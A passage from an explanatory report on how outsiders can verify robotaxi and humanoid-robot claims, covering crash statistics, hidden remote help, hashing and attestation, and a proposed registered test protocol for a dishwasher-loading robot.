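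The rules don't require companies to report mileage, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to require it. NHTSA declined because it collects the reports as an early warning of defects, not for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also declined to add independent verification, which it said would delay reports and add to companies' work, but it does check police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes missing from the data. Consumer Reports objects in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the amended rules don't meaningfully address underreporting. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule on assessing automated driving with repeatable tests, which may eventually provide a better basis for comparison.

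Even a simple count from the database requires a lot of data cleaning. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse. For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024 on vehicles automated enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. They had 977 incidents after removing duplicates, and 736 after also removing those that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of those 736 to the police.

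### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo divides the number of its cars in crashes, regardless of fault, by the miles they drove. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate.

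By this method, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate for injury crashes would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS checked the comparison by reading the companies' descriptions of each crash and keeping only the crashes that a person might have reported, instead of adjusting the human figures. By the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had been in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

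The two analyses look much further apart in San Francisco, where Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes and the IIHS study found 35% fewer crashes of all severities. For injury crashes alone, the study's figures give a 76% reduction. The human benchmarks differ far more. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the study's is 1.27, because it covers the whole urban area and makes no adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars work and people crash more, which is reasonable but accounts for a lot of the 90%. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower than the study's benchmark. An outsider can therefore be confident that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but much less confident about the size of the difference.

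Empty cars may explain some of the reduction in injuries, because they have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. But Waymo says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%, a drop that empty cars can't explain.

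Other limits are harder to address. Waymo leaves out crashes that its car may have helped cause without touching anyone, to match police data, which don't count such vehicles either. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't by itself make a car safe. Waymo also pools data from every software release since its driverless service began. The record is therefore good evidence about the fleet over those years, but a claim about the current version would need data from miles driven on that version.

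| Figure | Can an outsider recompute it? |
|---|---|
| Waymo's crash counts | Yes, because Waymo lists the federal report number of each crash |
| Human crash rates in the same areas | Yes, from state crash records and public mileage data |
| Waymo's driverless mileage | No, the totals come from Waymo |
| Other robotaxi companies' crash rates | No, because they don't publish their driverless mileage |
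| How often people help Waymo's cars remotely | No, Waymo's safety data give no rate |

### Tesla's figures

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In November 2025 the company stated on its website that cars using it went about 5.1 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 0.7 million for the average US driver. An outsider can calculate that the first figure is about seven times the second, but it is harder to establish what that ratio measures.

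The driver of these cars is supposed to take over when the software makes a mistake, so Tesla's figure measures the driver and the software together. If drivers prevent nine in ten of the major collisions that the software would otherwise cause, the software alone would have one about every 510,000 miles, which is worse than the average driver. If drivers prevent only one in ten, the software alone would go about 4.6 million miles between major collisions, which is far better than the average driver. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often drivers took over and what would have happened if they hadn't, and the collision figure includes neither. Owners can also switch the system off on the roads where they trust it least.

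Public records don't supply the missing data. California's disengagement reports excluded systems that need constant supervision, and the federal reports on such systems cover only the more serious crashes. Tesla also runs robotaxis, whose crashes fall under stricter federal reporting rules. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can work out a company's crash rate without its driverless mileage, which only Waymo provides.

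### Remote help

A car with an empty driver's seat may still rely on a person elsewhere. California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who steer or brake the car in real time, from remote assistants, who give it information or a new goal while the car does the driving. An assistant might, for example, confirm that a lane is closed. Waymo describes its system as remote assistance and cites an independent audit that found it consistent with industry practice. An audit can establish what kind of help people give, but a buyer would also want to know how often they give it.

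The federal crash data don't separate the two roles. In the database that Teoh and colleagues used, every crash coded as having only a remote operator came from Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service. Every crash coded as having no operator came from Waymo, although Waymo also uses remote assistance. Someone who took those codes literally would wrongly conclude that only Cruise had people helping remotely.

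The unit used to report human assistance also matters. In late 2023 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The New York Times had reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Both could be true of the same cars if each episode was short, but "98% autonomous" sounds different from "needs help several times per trip". Sunday's figure of 99.8% of laundry time without teleoperation also doesn't show how often operators intervened.

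California's new immobilization reports will cover only part of this. A stop counts if a remote driver gets the stuck car moving, but not if a remote assistant does so by giving the car advice, however long the stop lasted. A company could therefore improve its record by replacing remote drivers with remote assistants, without making its cars better at driving by themselves.

### Robots in factories and warehouses

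The crash-reporting rules apply to vehicles on public roads, so outsiders know much less about robots that load parts or move boxes indoors. They mostly have totals from the maker, sometimes with the customer's agreement.

Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is the best-known example. Figure's CEO, Brett Adcock, had described a fleet of robots doing end-to-end work for BMW. In April 2025, Jason Del Rey reported in Fortune that, according to BMW, only one robot at a time was loading metal parts for welding, and that until recently this had happened only outside production hours. Adcock rejected the article and threatened to sue.

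That November, Figure reported that the project had totaled more than 1,250 hours of work, 90,000 parts loaded and 30,000 cars. BMW gave the same totals in 2026. BMW's confirmation is good evidence because the company knows whether the parts reached its welding line. But it can't be treated as a second count, because the matching totals may well come from the same log, and BMW also benefits from looking modern. The confirmation also doesn't show that Adcock's earlier description was accurate, because a robot can do real production work in November without a fleet having done it in April.

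The totals are less informative than they seem. The robot loaded three parts per car, so the counts of 90,000 parts and 30,000 cars measure the same work. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, in a project that lasted most of a year. At Figure's target of 84 seconds per cycle, the robot would have completed about 53,600 cycles in that time, not 30,000. It may have been slower at first or spent time waiting for the line, but outsiders can't tell which.

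The hours also don't show how autonomous the robot was. Figure listed zero interventions per shift as a target, but it didn't publish the number that occurred. A total of 1,250 hours is compatible with one rescue per shift, which would be 125, or with one every five minutes, which would be 15,000. If Figure had reported no interventions at all, the hours would have become very informative. With no events in $T$ hours, and assuming they occur at random at a steady rate, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

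$$\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T},$$

so an outsider could have concluded that the robot needed help less than once in about 417 hours.

Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, or plastic bins, at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. GXO has confirmed that it uses the robots under a commercial contract, though the count comes from Agility. A paying customer is some evidence that the robots are useful, but neither the contract nor the count gives a success rate. The count would be the same if workers had needed to help with one tote in 20, or about 5,000 in all.

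Neither total comes from an independent observer. The closest thing to outside observation of such work is Figure's package-sorting stream, but Figure ran that demonstration itself, and it wasn't at a customer's site. BMW or GXO could let an outsider score a random sample of shifts from recordings, which would cost little and provide much better evidence than another such total.

### Rare failures and missing ones

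Long service can expose problems that evaluators may not think to test. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo has since updated its software for such blackouts. The stops had a common cause, so they don't count as 1,593 independent failures, and millions of ordinary trips beforehand had given little warning of them. Crash statistics don't include such stops unless they lead to a collision.

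Even a large fleet may not have driven enough miles to show how often the rarest events happen. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. The expected number at the human rate in the same areas is about 1.1, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Ruling out the human rate at 95% confidence would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

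Machines wear out in service but hardly at all in a test of a few hundred trials, so service records can show which parts fail. Figure reported that the forearm failed more often than any other part of its robots at BMW. A maker gains little by inventing such a detail, and a buyer planning for repairs needs it more than another demonstration video.

Some failures never appear in records that outsiders can see. Before the new rules, California's DMV learned of stuck robotaxis only through social media and news reports. Companies can also leave out details of the failures they report. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle knocked the person into its path. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video of the incident before the dragging began.

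Logs also leave out the tasks that nobody gave the machine. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its cities have little snow, so the record can't support a claim about either. Home robots will have the same problem in a less obvious form, because owners learn what their robot is bad at. Suppose a dishwasher robot succeeds with 98% of easy loads and 40% of awkward ones, and 30% of loads are awkward. Its true success rate is about 81%, so a claim of 90% is false. But if the owners soon start loading the awkward ones themselves, the robot's log will show 98%. To catch this, someone would have to record the loads that people did by hand, and few households are likely to do that.

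## Establishing what was tested and who was in control

Videos, trials and service logs are evidence about a system only if outsiders know which software was running and whether anyone was helping it. An evaluator can write a strict success rule, run plenty of trials and score them blind, and still get a misleading result in at least five ways:

- A hidden operator steers the robot the whole time.
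- A remote helper steps in only at hard moments, such as when a plate jams in the rack.
- The developer has scripted the robot's movements for the test site.
- The developer has privately fine-tuned the policy on the test scene.
- The version under test differs from the one on sale.

Even a little secret help can make a robot much more likely to pass a test. A robot with a true success rate just under 90% has about a 5% chance of passing the test that requires 29 successes in 29 trials to confirm "at least nine times in ten". If a helper can secretly rescue one failing trial, that chance rises to about 20%. Spot checks may well miss such help. If a helper steps in during 5 of 100 trials and the evaluator closely inspects ten trials picked at random, the inspection has only a 42% chance of including any of the five.

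Testers can run the wrong version by mistake. In their LIBERO experiments with reworded instructions, Li and colleagues discovered that a routing bug had caused the standard controller to run under another controller's name. The mislabeled run's success rates were within two percentage points of the standard controller's earlier results, so the scores alone looked ordinary.

### What people can tell by watching

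People are bad at spotting a remote operator in robot videos. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed such videos to 9,341 people in six countries. Those who saw them without labels correctly judged whether a video contained teleoperation 52.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They suspected an operator in 64.7% of the teleoperated videos, but also in 55.4% of the others. All the videos came from the institute where Nakajima worked, so the figures might differ for other robots.

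Another group, which saw text stating whether each video contained teleoperation, was only 2.9 points more accurate, so many viewers apparently don't absorb such labels.

It is no easier to tell whether a person or an AI system is controlling a robot from its conversation than from its movement. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people short clips of a Unitree G1 talking and gesturing, sometimes controlled by a person and sometimes by an AI system. Participants rated the clips on a scale from −10 (AI) to 10 (human), and the average ratings for human-controlled and AI-controlled clips differed by 0.34.

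### Xpeng's IRON

On 5 November 2025 the Chinese carmaker Xpeng unveiled IRON, a humanoid robot that walked down a stage like a fashion model, and many people online insisted that it was a woman in disguise. According to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*, Xpeng released a video of IRON's inner workings the next morning to prove that it was a robot. That evening the company powered IRON up on stage and cut open the covering on its leg to show the machinery.

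The cut was strong evidence that no person was inside, but it exposed only a leg. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* reports that some sceptics then claimed the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg. Opening the chest would have been more persuasive.

However, the cut provided no evidence about who or what was controlling the robot. The audience would have seen motors in the leg whether the robot was teleoperated, replaying a script or autonomous. KMJournal reports speculation that a person was secretly operating IRON. To address this, Xpeng would have needed a different demonstration, such as switching off the robot's network connection and letting someone from the audience put a chair in its path.

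### The trade-off in RoboArena

An evaluator may be unable to see where a robot's commands come from even when nobody is hiding anything. In RoboArena, as in RoboChallenge, policies run on the developers' own computers. *RoboArena* gives good reasons for this. Evaluators don't need powerful computers, developers can make sure their policies run properly, and companies can take part without handing over their weights, the learned numbers that make up a policy. A competitor with a copy of the weights could use the policy for free.

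Evaluators in RoboArena can't see whether the named policy, another model or a person is sending the commands. Because they choose the scenes and tasks themselves, scripting and private fine-tuning on the scene are impractical, but a person could easily handle a surprise task. No evidence suggests that anyone has entered a hidden operator, who would have to be available whenever a volunteer chose to run a trial, but the design couldn't rule it out.

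RoboArena records everything the robot observes and every command it receives, so if a policy's weights are public, a sceptic could later feed it the recorded images and see whether it produces similar commands. The commands wouldn't have to be identical, because a model that involves randomness can give different outputs for the same input, as Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*.

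### Cutting the network

The most direct way to rule out a remote operator is to run the policy at the test site with no outside connections. The evaluator loads the policy onto the robot or a computer beside it, unplugs the network cables, removes any SIM card, and switches off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. A wireless emergency stop can stay if it can only stop the robot. An evaluator who doesn't trust the robot's own settings can use a shielded room that blocks radio signals, though that would be hard to arrange for a test in a home kitchen.

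Disconnecting the robot from the network rules out both continuous remote control and occasional remote help, but it doesn't rule out scripting or private fine-tuning, which work just as well offline. The main objection is from developers, who may not want their weights on someone else's computer. That objection is weak for a robot that carries its own computer. Figure said that Helix 02 ran entirely on board during its package-sorting stream, so a visitor could have cut the network without getting access to the weights.

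Some systems need a network connection. RoboColosseum tested general AI models that run in their makers' data centres, so cutting the network would have stopped the robot. The evaluator of such a system has to record its traffic instead, and the claim should state that the system depends on a remote computer.

### Watching for radio traffic

If the robot has to stay online, an evaluator can measure how much data it sends and receives. Steering a robot from another building normally takes live video from the robot and a steady stream of commands to it. If the evaluator detects no traffic, ordinary teleoperation is very unlikely.

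Detecting traffic is much less informative, because many robots communicate constantly for other reasons. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that the Unitree G1 opens persistent encrypted connections within seconds of starting up and sends status reports every 300 seconds. One program on the robot manages software updates and receives commands. The investigators could read the data only because they captured it inside the robot before encryption. Someone monitoring the radio signals from outside couldn't have distinguished a software update from a movement command.

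A careful cheat could also keep the traffic low, because a hint about which plate to pick up takes only a few bytes and a helper who can see the robot doesn't need a video feed. Recording equipment can be as cheap as a laptop, but interpreting the recordings takes an expert.

### Choosing the task at the last minute

An evaluator can defeat scripts and private fine-tuning by choosing the place, the objects and the instruction just before the trial. Scripts fail for the same reason as in the apple test, and a developer can't fine-tune on a kitchen that hasn't been chosen yet.

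"Last minute" has to mean hours at most. The developers in ArmnetBench fine-tuned policies on 50 demonstrations per task. A team could record that many in an afternoon if each took two or three minutes. Li and colleagues took about an hour to retrain a simulated arm's policy to cope with reworded instructions. A company that learns on Friday which home it will visit on Monday has plenty of time to prepare if it can get into the home or build a copy.

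Choosing the home and the load late doesn't stop a hidden operator from controlling the system, and it makes results noisier because some homes and loads are harder than others. Drawing them from a list fixed in advance prevents the evaluator from picking something unfairly easy or hard.

### Fixing the version with a hash

A cryptographic hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, like the ones ManipulationNet takes of video frames. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as a string of 64 characters. Changing a single number among billions of weights gives a completely different string, and nobody can work out the weights from the string. In the dishwasher test, a developer could use a hash to commit to one version without revealing it:

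1. The developer puts the weights and settings into one file, $F$, calculates $h=\text{SHA-256}(F)$ and publishes $h$ alongside the claim.
2. The evaluator then draws the homes at random.
3. Before the first trial, the evaluator calculates the hash of the file on the robot and checks that it equals $h$. A second check after the last trial confirms that no update has replaced the file.
4. Later, anyone with access to the file on a robot from a shop can calculate its hash. If it equals $h$, the shop's robot has the same policy file that the evaluator tested.

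To cheat, the developer would need to find two different files with the same hash, which would take around $2^{128}$ attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, the search would take about ten trillion years.

Publishing the hash $h$ before the homes are drawn means that the policy can't have trained on the chosen homes unless they were already in its data. But the hash is not evidence that the file is controlling the robot. A developer could also publish hashes for 50 versions and later point to the best one, so each claim should have exactly one hash.

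Calculating a hash takes almost no effort, but every update needs a new hash and, strictly speaking, a new test. Figure went from Helix 02 to Helix 2.5 in eight months, and a company that updates its robots every week will find this burdensome. A hash also doesn't cover the robot's hardware. An evaluator can avoid a specially prepared robot by buying one as an ordinary customer, which would cost $20,000 for 1X's NEO.

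### Checking the software that is running

Evaluators can't always open the file themselves, and a dishonest robot could display whatever hash they expect. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip that keeps a record of the software that the computer loads. As each component loads, the computer calculates its hash $m$, and the chip updates a stored value $R$:

$$R_{\text{new}}=H(R_{\text{old}}\,\|\,m),$$

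where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order. The evaluator sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with $R$, using a key that never leaves the chip. If the signature is valid and $R$ matches the value for the approved software, the evaluator has good evidence that this software was loaded. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old answer.

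Sokolov tried this on an emulated chip, with a stand-in for the model file. Swapping the stand-in produced a mismatch, a replayed old answer failed the freshness check, and substituting a different result invalidated the signature. The experiment shows that the steps work together, but it used neither a robot nor a real security chip.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a language model inside a protected part of a processor, where even the computer's owner can't read the memory. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the auditor supplies an encrypted test, and the hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of both to the score. The same approach could ease RoboArena's trade-off by letting a robot test site run a company's policy without being able to copy it.

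The prototype is far too slow for a robot. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost about 48 times as much per token. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. They also suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the method after an accident to prove which model was controlling the car.

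Attestation still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Software can also change after it is checked but before it is used, a weakness that *Privadome* (2022) acknowledges in its prototype for delivery drones. A more basic gap for robots is that the approved software may include a teleoperation mode. The attestation would stay valid while a person controlled the robot, so someone still has to check where the commands come from.

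### Signed logs and signed video

A useful log contains enough to reconstruct what happened. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording the model version, the hardware, the robot's observations, proposed and executed actions, interventions and timing. Recording both kinds of action is especially helpful for detecting outside control. If the policy proposed moving left and the arm moved right, either a person or another program stepped in.

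To make later editing detectable, the robot can sign each log entry and include the hash of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Sending the latest hash to an outside server at regular intervals shows that the entries existed by then. A developer then can't remove an intervention unnoticed after the test, but can still leave it out in the first place, a problem Sokolov describes as "the witness is also the suspect". Logs from people's homes also raise privacy problems, and developers may object that a full record of observations and movements is what a competitor needs to train a copy of the policy.

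Signed video works in a similar way. Under C2PA, an open standard for recording where media came from, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a file. The record contains a hash of the content and details such as the device and any edits. If someone changes the footage without updating the record, the hash no longer matches, so viewers who trust the signer can rule out undisclosed changes since signing. But a genuine video can still show a robot that someone is controlling from the next room, and the record doesn't show how many other takes the developer recorded. Signing adds little work for someone with a suitable camera, but the evaluator has to keep the signed original because some websites remove the record.

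Of all these safeguards, only last-minute tasks are in regular use for checking what robots can do.

| Safeguard | Closest use on robots |
|---|---|
| Running on site with the network cut | ArmnetBench runs policies on its own workstation, and DARPA's competition interrupted the connection |
| Watching for radio traffic | A security study of the Unitree G1, which wasn't a capability test |
| Last-minute tasks and objects | RoboArena and RoboColosseum |
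| Hash of the weights before the test | Apparently none; known from software distribution and a language-model prototype |
| Hardware attestation | A delivery-drone prototype |
| Signed, time-stamped logs | Research prototypes |
| Signed video | Apparently none with C2PA, which comes from photography and news; ManipulationNet checks video against fingerprints taken during the trial |

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) cites Black Block Recorder, a 2019 system that used a blockchain to make robot logs hard to alter.

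### Event recorders for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal status. The recorder was mainly meant to help investigators work out why a robot had caused an accident. The same data could help to check a capability claim, provided the recorder also stores who or what issued each command.

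An aircraft's recorder is trustworthy largely because the airline doesn't control it. Sokolov points out that the recorder's manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. If a robot's maker builds the recorder, holds the keys and decides who may read the data, the record is closer to the maker's own account than to independent evidence.

Winfield's team built versions of the ethical black box for two research robots, e-puck and MIRO, and published a draft open standard. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the first draft covered only what data to save and in what format. The University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* reports that the team later presented the standard to policymakers and robotics experts at a UK parliamentary group's roundtable.

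IEEE 7001, a broader standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. Winfield's slides, hosted by the University of York, present standards like this and event recorders as complementary, since the standards set requirements and the recorders supply the data. There is little public evidence that makers of commercial humanoids have adopted either IEEE 7001 or the black-box draft.

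Legislation may have more effect. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current rules on 20 January 2027 (The Robot Report, 2026), will require machines to identify, in an easily accessible form, the software they need to operate safely. Machines must also collect evidence of changes to their software. Manufacturers must enable a log of software interventions and safety-software versions that covers five years after each upload. Manufacturers of machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year.

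These rules will help outsiders less than they seem to. Only national authorities, not buyers or journalists, can demand the logs, and they must make a reasoned request. The required software identification may not cover a policy's weights if the maker treats the safety system as separate. "Intervention" in these provisions means tampering with or changing the machine's software or hardware, so a log that meets the rules might not record a person steering the robot through a chore.

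### Grading human involvement

People can help a robot to many different degrees. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review, describes a spectrum from teleoperation through various kinds of human involvement to full autonomy. In one arrangement it covers, an experimenter approves each AI-generated reply before the robot speaks. China's 2026 standards for humanoids include a five-level scale of intelligence, according to Robot Today. But a buyer also needs to know how much help a robot had in a particular trial, which a general rating of the robot can't provide. A graded statement could look like this:

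| Grade | What people did during the trial | Log evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Full teleoperation | Steered every movement | The developer's statement is enough |
| 1. Shared control | Steered some functions while the policy controlled others | The source of every command, separately for each function |
| 2. Takeovers | Took control at times, or helped physically | The start, end and reason for each takeover, plus video of the whole room |
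| 3. Advice | Gave hints, new goals or approvals, but never steered | Every message to the robot, with its time and content |
| 4. Standby | Could have helped, but didn't | A complete record of incoming messages and operator devices, showing no help, plus video of the room |
| 5. No help possible | Nothing; nobody could reach the robot except to stop it | Proof of the network cut, plus video of the room |

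Every grade above 0 also needs the policy's version and hash. Grade 0 needs little evidence because a developer has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much a person did.

A trial's grade should reflect the most help the robot received at any point. If Optimus walked under its own policy while a person spoke through it, the trial would be grade 1. A laundry job in which an operator took over for ten seconds would be grade 2, even if the robot worked alone for the other 99.8% of the time. A Waymo trip in which an assistant confirmed a closed lane would be grade 3. Developers should report the number of trials in each grade and their success rates, because an average would hide the difference between a robot that needs advice once a month and one that needs it every time it uses a sink.

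Some of the necessary data already exist. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) describes a facility whose control dashboard shows the state of the network, the teleoperation system and the operator's touch-feedback device. A developer with a similar system could save those readings for each trial.

The dishwasher claim allows no human help, so only trials at grades 4 and 5 can count as successes. The robot's unaided performance may be identical at both grades, but an outsider has to trust that the log is complete at grade 4. An evaluator who personally disconnected the robot for a grade 5 trial needs to trust much less.

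## A protocol for claims that outsiders can verify

Once an evaluator knows which system is running and who is controlling it, most of the remaining work is to agree on the rules in advance and publish the results, whatever they are. The proposed protocol has nine steps. Robotics labs, clinical trials and household surveys already use much of it, and the last column of the table marks what is new.

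| Step | Existing practice | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State all six parts of the claim | Sunday's Solve standard asks for some of them | Version and human help are compulsory |
| 2. Register the claim, success rule and stopping rule | Clinical-trial registries | A public registry for robot claims |
| 3. Define the places and objects, and sample from them | Household surveys | Random samples of homes for robot tests |
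| 4. Appoint and pay an evaluator | Random assignment of pollution auditors in India | A registry that assigns evaluators by lot |
| 5. Fix the version and the grade of human involvement | Software hashes | The grades from 0 to 5 |
| 6. Run blinded trials, with a comparison if possible | Toyota's and RoboArena's trials | Unlabelled photographs of robots' and people's work |
| 7. Publish every trial, including aborted ones | ManipulationNet registers each trial as it starts | No veto for the developer |
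| 8. Give one of three verdicts | Standard statistical tests | "Undecided" as a formal result |
| 9. Set an expiry date and conditions for retesting | Time-limited product certificates | A short check after each update |

### Writing and registering the claim

Some officials already ask companies for most of what the first step requires. *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, a form on the Beijing city government's website for planning humanoid deployments, has a sample entry for a robot that plugs high-voltage test leads into battery packs. The robot must recognise connectors with at least 98% accuracy, position plugs to within half a millimetre, take no more than 15 seconds per cycle and succeed at least 99% of the time. The entry would be a complete claim if it also included a software version, a list of connectors and a limit on human help.

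Confirming a claimed 99% success rate takes 299 successes in a row, or about 75 minutes of testing at 15 seconds per trial. Developers of factory robots therefore have little excuse for leaving such claims untested.

Registration stops a developer from testing repeatedly and announcing only the best result. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming a claim, a developer that runs ten separate tests has a 40% chance of at least one false confirmation. The registry should therefore list every test, including any the developer abandons. Before anyone sees a result, it should also record the reasons an evaluator may discard a trial, such as a power cut.

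### Sampling places and objects

A developer that chooses the starting positions can largely determine the success rate. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that succeeded 86% of the time overall, with 95% of its failures coming from a quarter of the starting positions. Those figures imply a success rate of about 47% in that quarter and 99% everywhere else. A developer could have reported 99% from real trials by leaving out the hard quarter.

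Ankile and colleagues avoided this by testing each round of policies from 50 new positions, using a mathematical sequence to spread them evenly over the whole range. The operator followed a printed card to place the objects. Similarly, an evaluator can choose homes by drawing addresses at random from a list.

Households can refuse to host a test, and this can skew the results. Suppose half of a city's households would refuse, and the robot succeeds in 95% of the willing homes and 80% of the others. Its true success rate across the city is 87.5%, but the test will measure 95%. The evaluator should publish the refusal rate, and the claim should cover only households willing to host a test. Most companies would like to make a broader claim, but nobody can test it without entering homes that have refused.

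### Evaluators that the developer doesn't control

Evaluators who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. In a field experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

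The same arrangement would work for robots. The developer would pay the registry a fixed fee before the test, so the fee wouldn't depend on the verdict. The registry would choose at random from a list of qualified evaluators, and a second team would recheck a random sample of trials.

Independence also needs a definition. *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明*, the rules for a Beijing subsidy for newly developed robots, bars the company and the customer trying out its robot from holding more than 20% of each other's shares or having the same controlling owner. The company must also supply a test report from a nationally accredited laboratory. But it can presumably choose that laboratory itself, which leaves the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed.

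### Blinding, human help and aborted trials

In the *Mulligan* trials, operators saw only coded labels and ran the competing policies in shuffled order. The team scored 2,550 trials this way. This method works when several policies run on the same robot, but operators can usually identify a finished product by the maker's name on it. The scorer can still work blind by judging photographs of the finished job without knowing who or what did it.

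The same study shows why evaluators must separate a robot's own successes from those it achieved with human help. During training data collection, an operator could take over whenever a policy failed, and the human and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts, with no round below 90%. But on one task, putting a marker into a holder, the policy alone succeeded only 38% of the time after its first round of corrections.

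The protocol also needs a rule for aborted trials. Nguyen and colleagues scored trials that never ran because of a safety stop as failures, but for a capability claim it seems better to count only trials that began. Three safety stops could end the test with the result "undecided, halted for safety", which most buyers would find at least as worrying as a refutation.

### The dishwasher test from start to finish

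The invented company registers the claim that its robot loads the dishwasher unaided, within 30 minutes, at least nine times in ten. The claim covers households in one city that have a standard dishwasher and are willing to host a test. The company publishes the hash of one policy version and agrees to run the robot with the network cut, which is grade 5.

The registry assigns an evaluator, who buys three of the robots as an ordinary customer, checks their hashes, draws 180 homes at random and tests one load in each. Testing two loads in each of 108 homes would provide about as much information with 72 fewer visits if the correlation between loads in the same home were 0.2. But the evaluator would have to guess that correlation in advance, which testing one load per home avoids.

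The evaluator also registers these limits:

| Failures in 180 homes | Verdict | When the test ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Confirmed | At the 169th success |
| 12 to 25 | Undecided | After all 180 homes |
| 26 or more | Refuted | At the 26th failure |

If the robot's true success rate is exactly 90%, it has a 4.6% chance of 11 or fewer failures and a 3.6% chance of 26 or more. Stopping at the 26th failure doesn't add to the risk of error, because later trials can't lower the failure count and the final total is already certain to fall in the bottom row.

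If a robot succeeds 95% of the time, the test has an 81% chance of confirming the claim. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the test has about a 98% chance of refuting the claim, typically after about 130 homes. At 56%, the success rate of Figure's robots in their home trials, the test would usually end after about 60 homes.

The evening before the test, someone in the household loads the dishwasher and photographs the racks and the sink. The next day, two evaluators bring the robot, give it the instruction, start a timer and touch nothing but the emergency stop. They then photograph the racks and the sink again. A scorer elsewhere judges both sets of photographs without knowing which is which, and a separate log records breakages and time. The household's own loading provides a comparison that takes little extra work. If people often fail the success rule too, the rule may be too strict.

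Suppose the robot succeeds in 164 homes and fails in 16. In eight of the failures, it left a single item in the sink, usually a teaspoon. It broke something in three and ran out of time in three. In the other two, the evaluators had to press the emergency stop.

The robot succeeded 91% of the time, but the verdict is undecided because the confidence interval runs from 86% to 94%, so the true rate could be on either side of 90%. The company will probably argue that a forgotten teaspoon hardly matters. Counting the eight teaspoon loads as successes would leave only eight failures and confirm the claim. But the registered rule required every item to be in a rack, and the company could have registered a rule that allowed one stray teaspoon.

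The trials rule out a true rate below 86%, and the evaluator should publish that limit with the verdict. If the company had claimed 85%, the same result would have confirmed the claim.

The rough costs below assume that each team visits two homes a day, one household in ten agrees to take part, and a robot costs $20,000, the same as 1X's NEO. The other prices are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
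|---|---|---|
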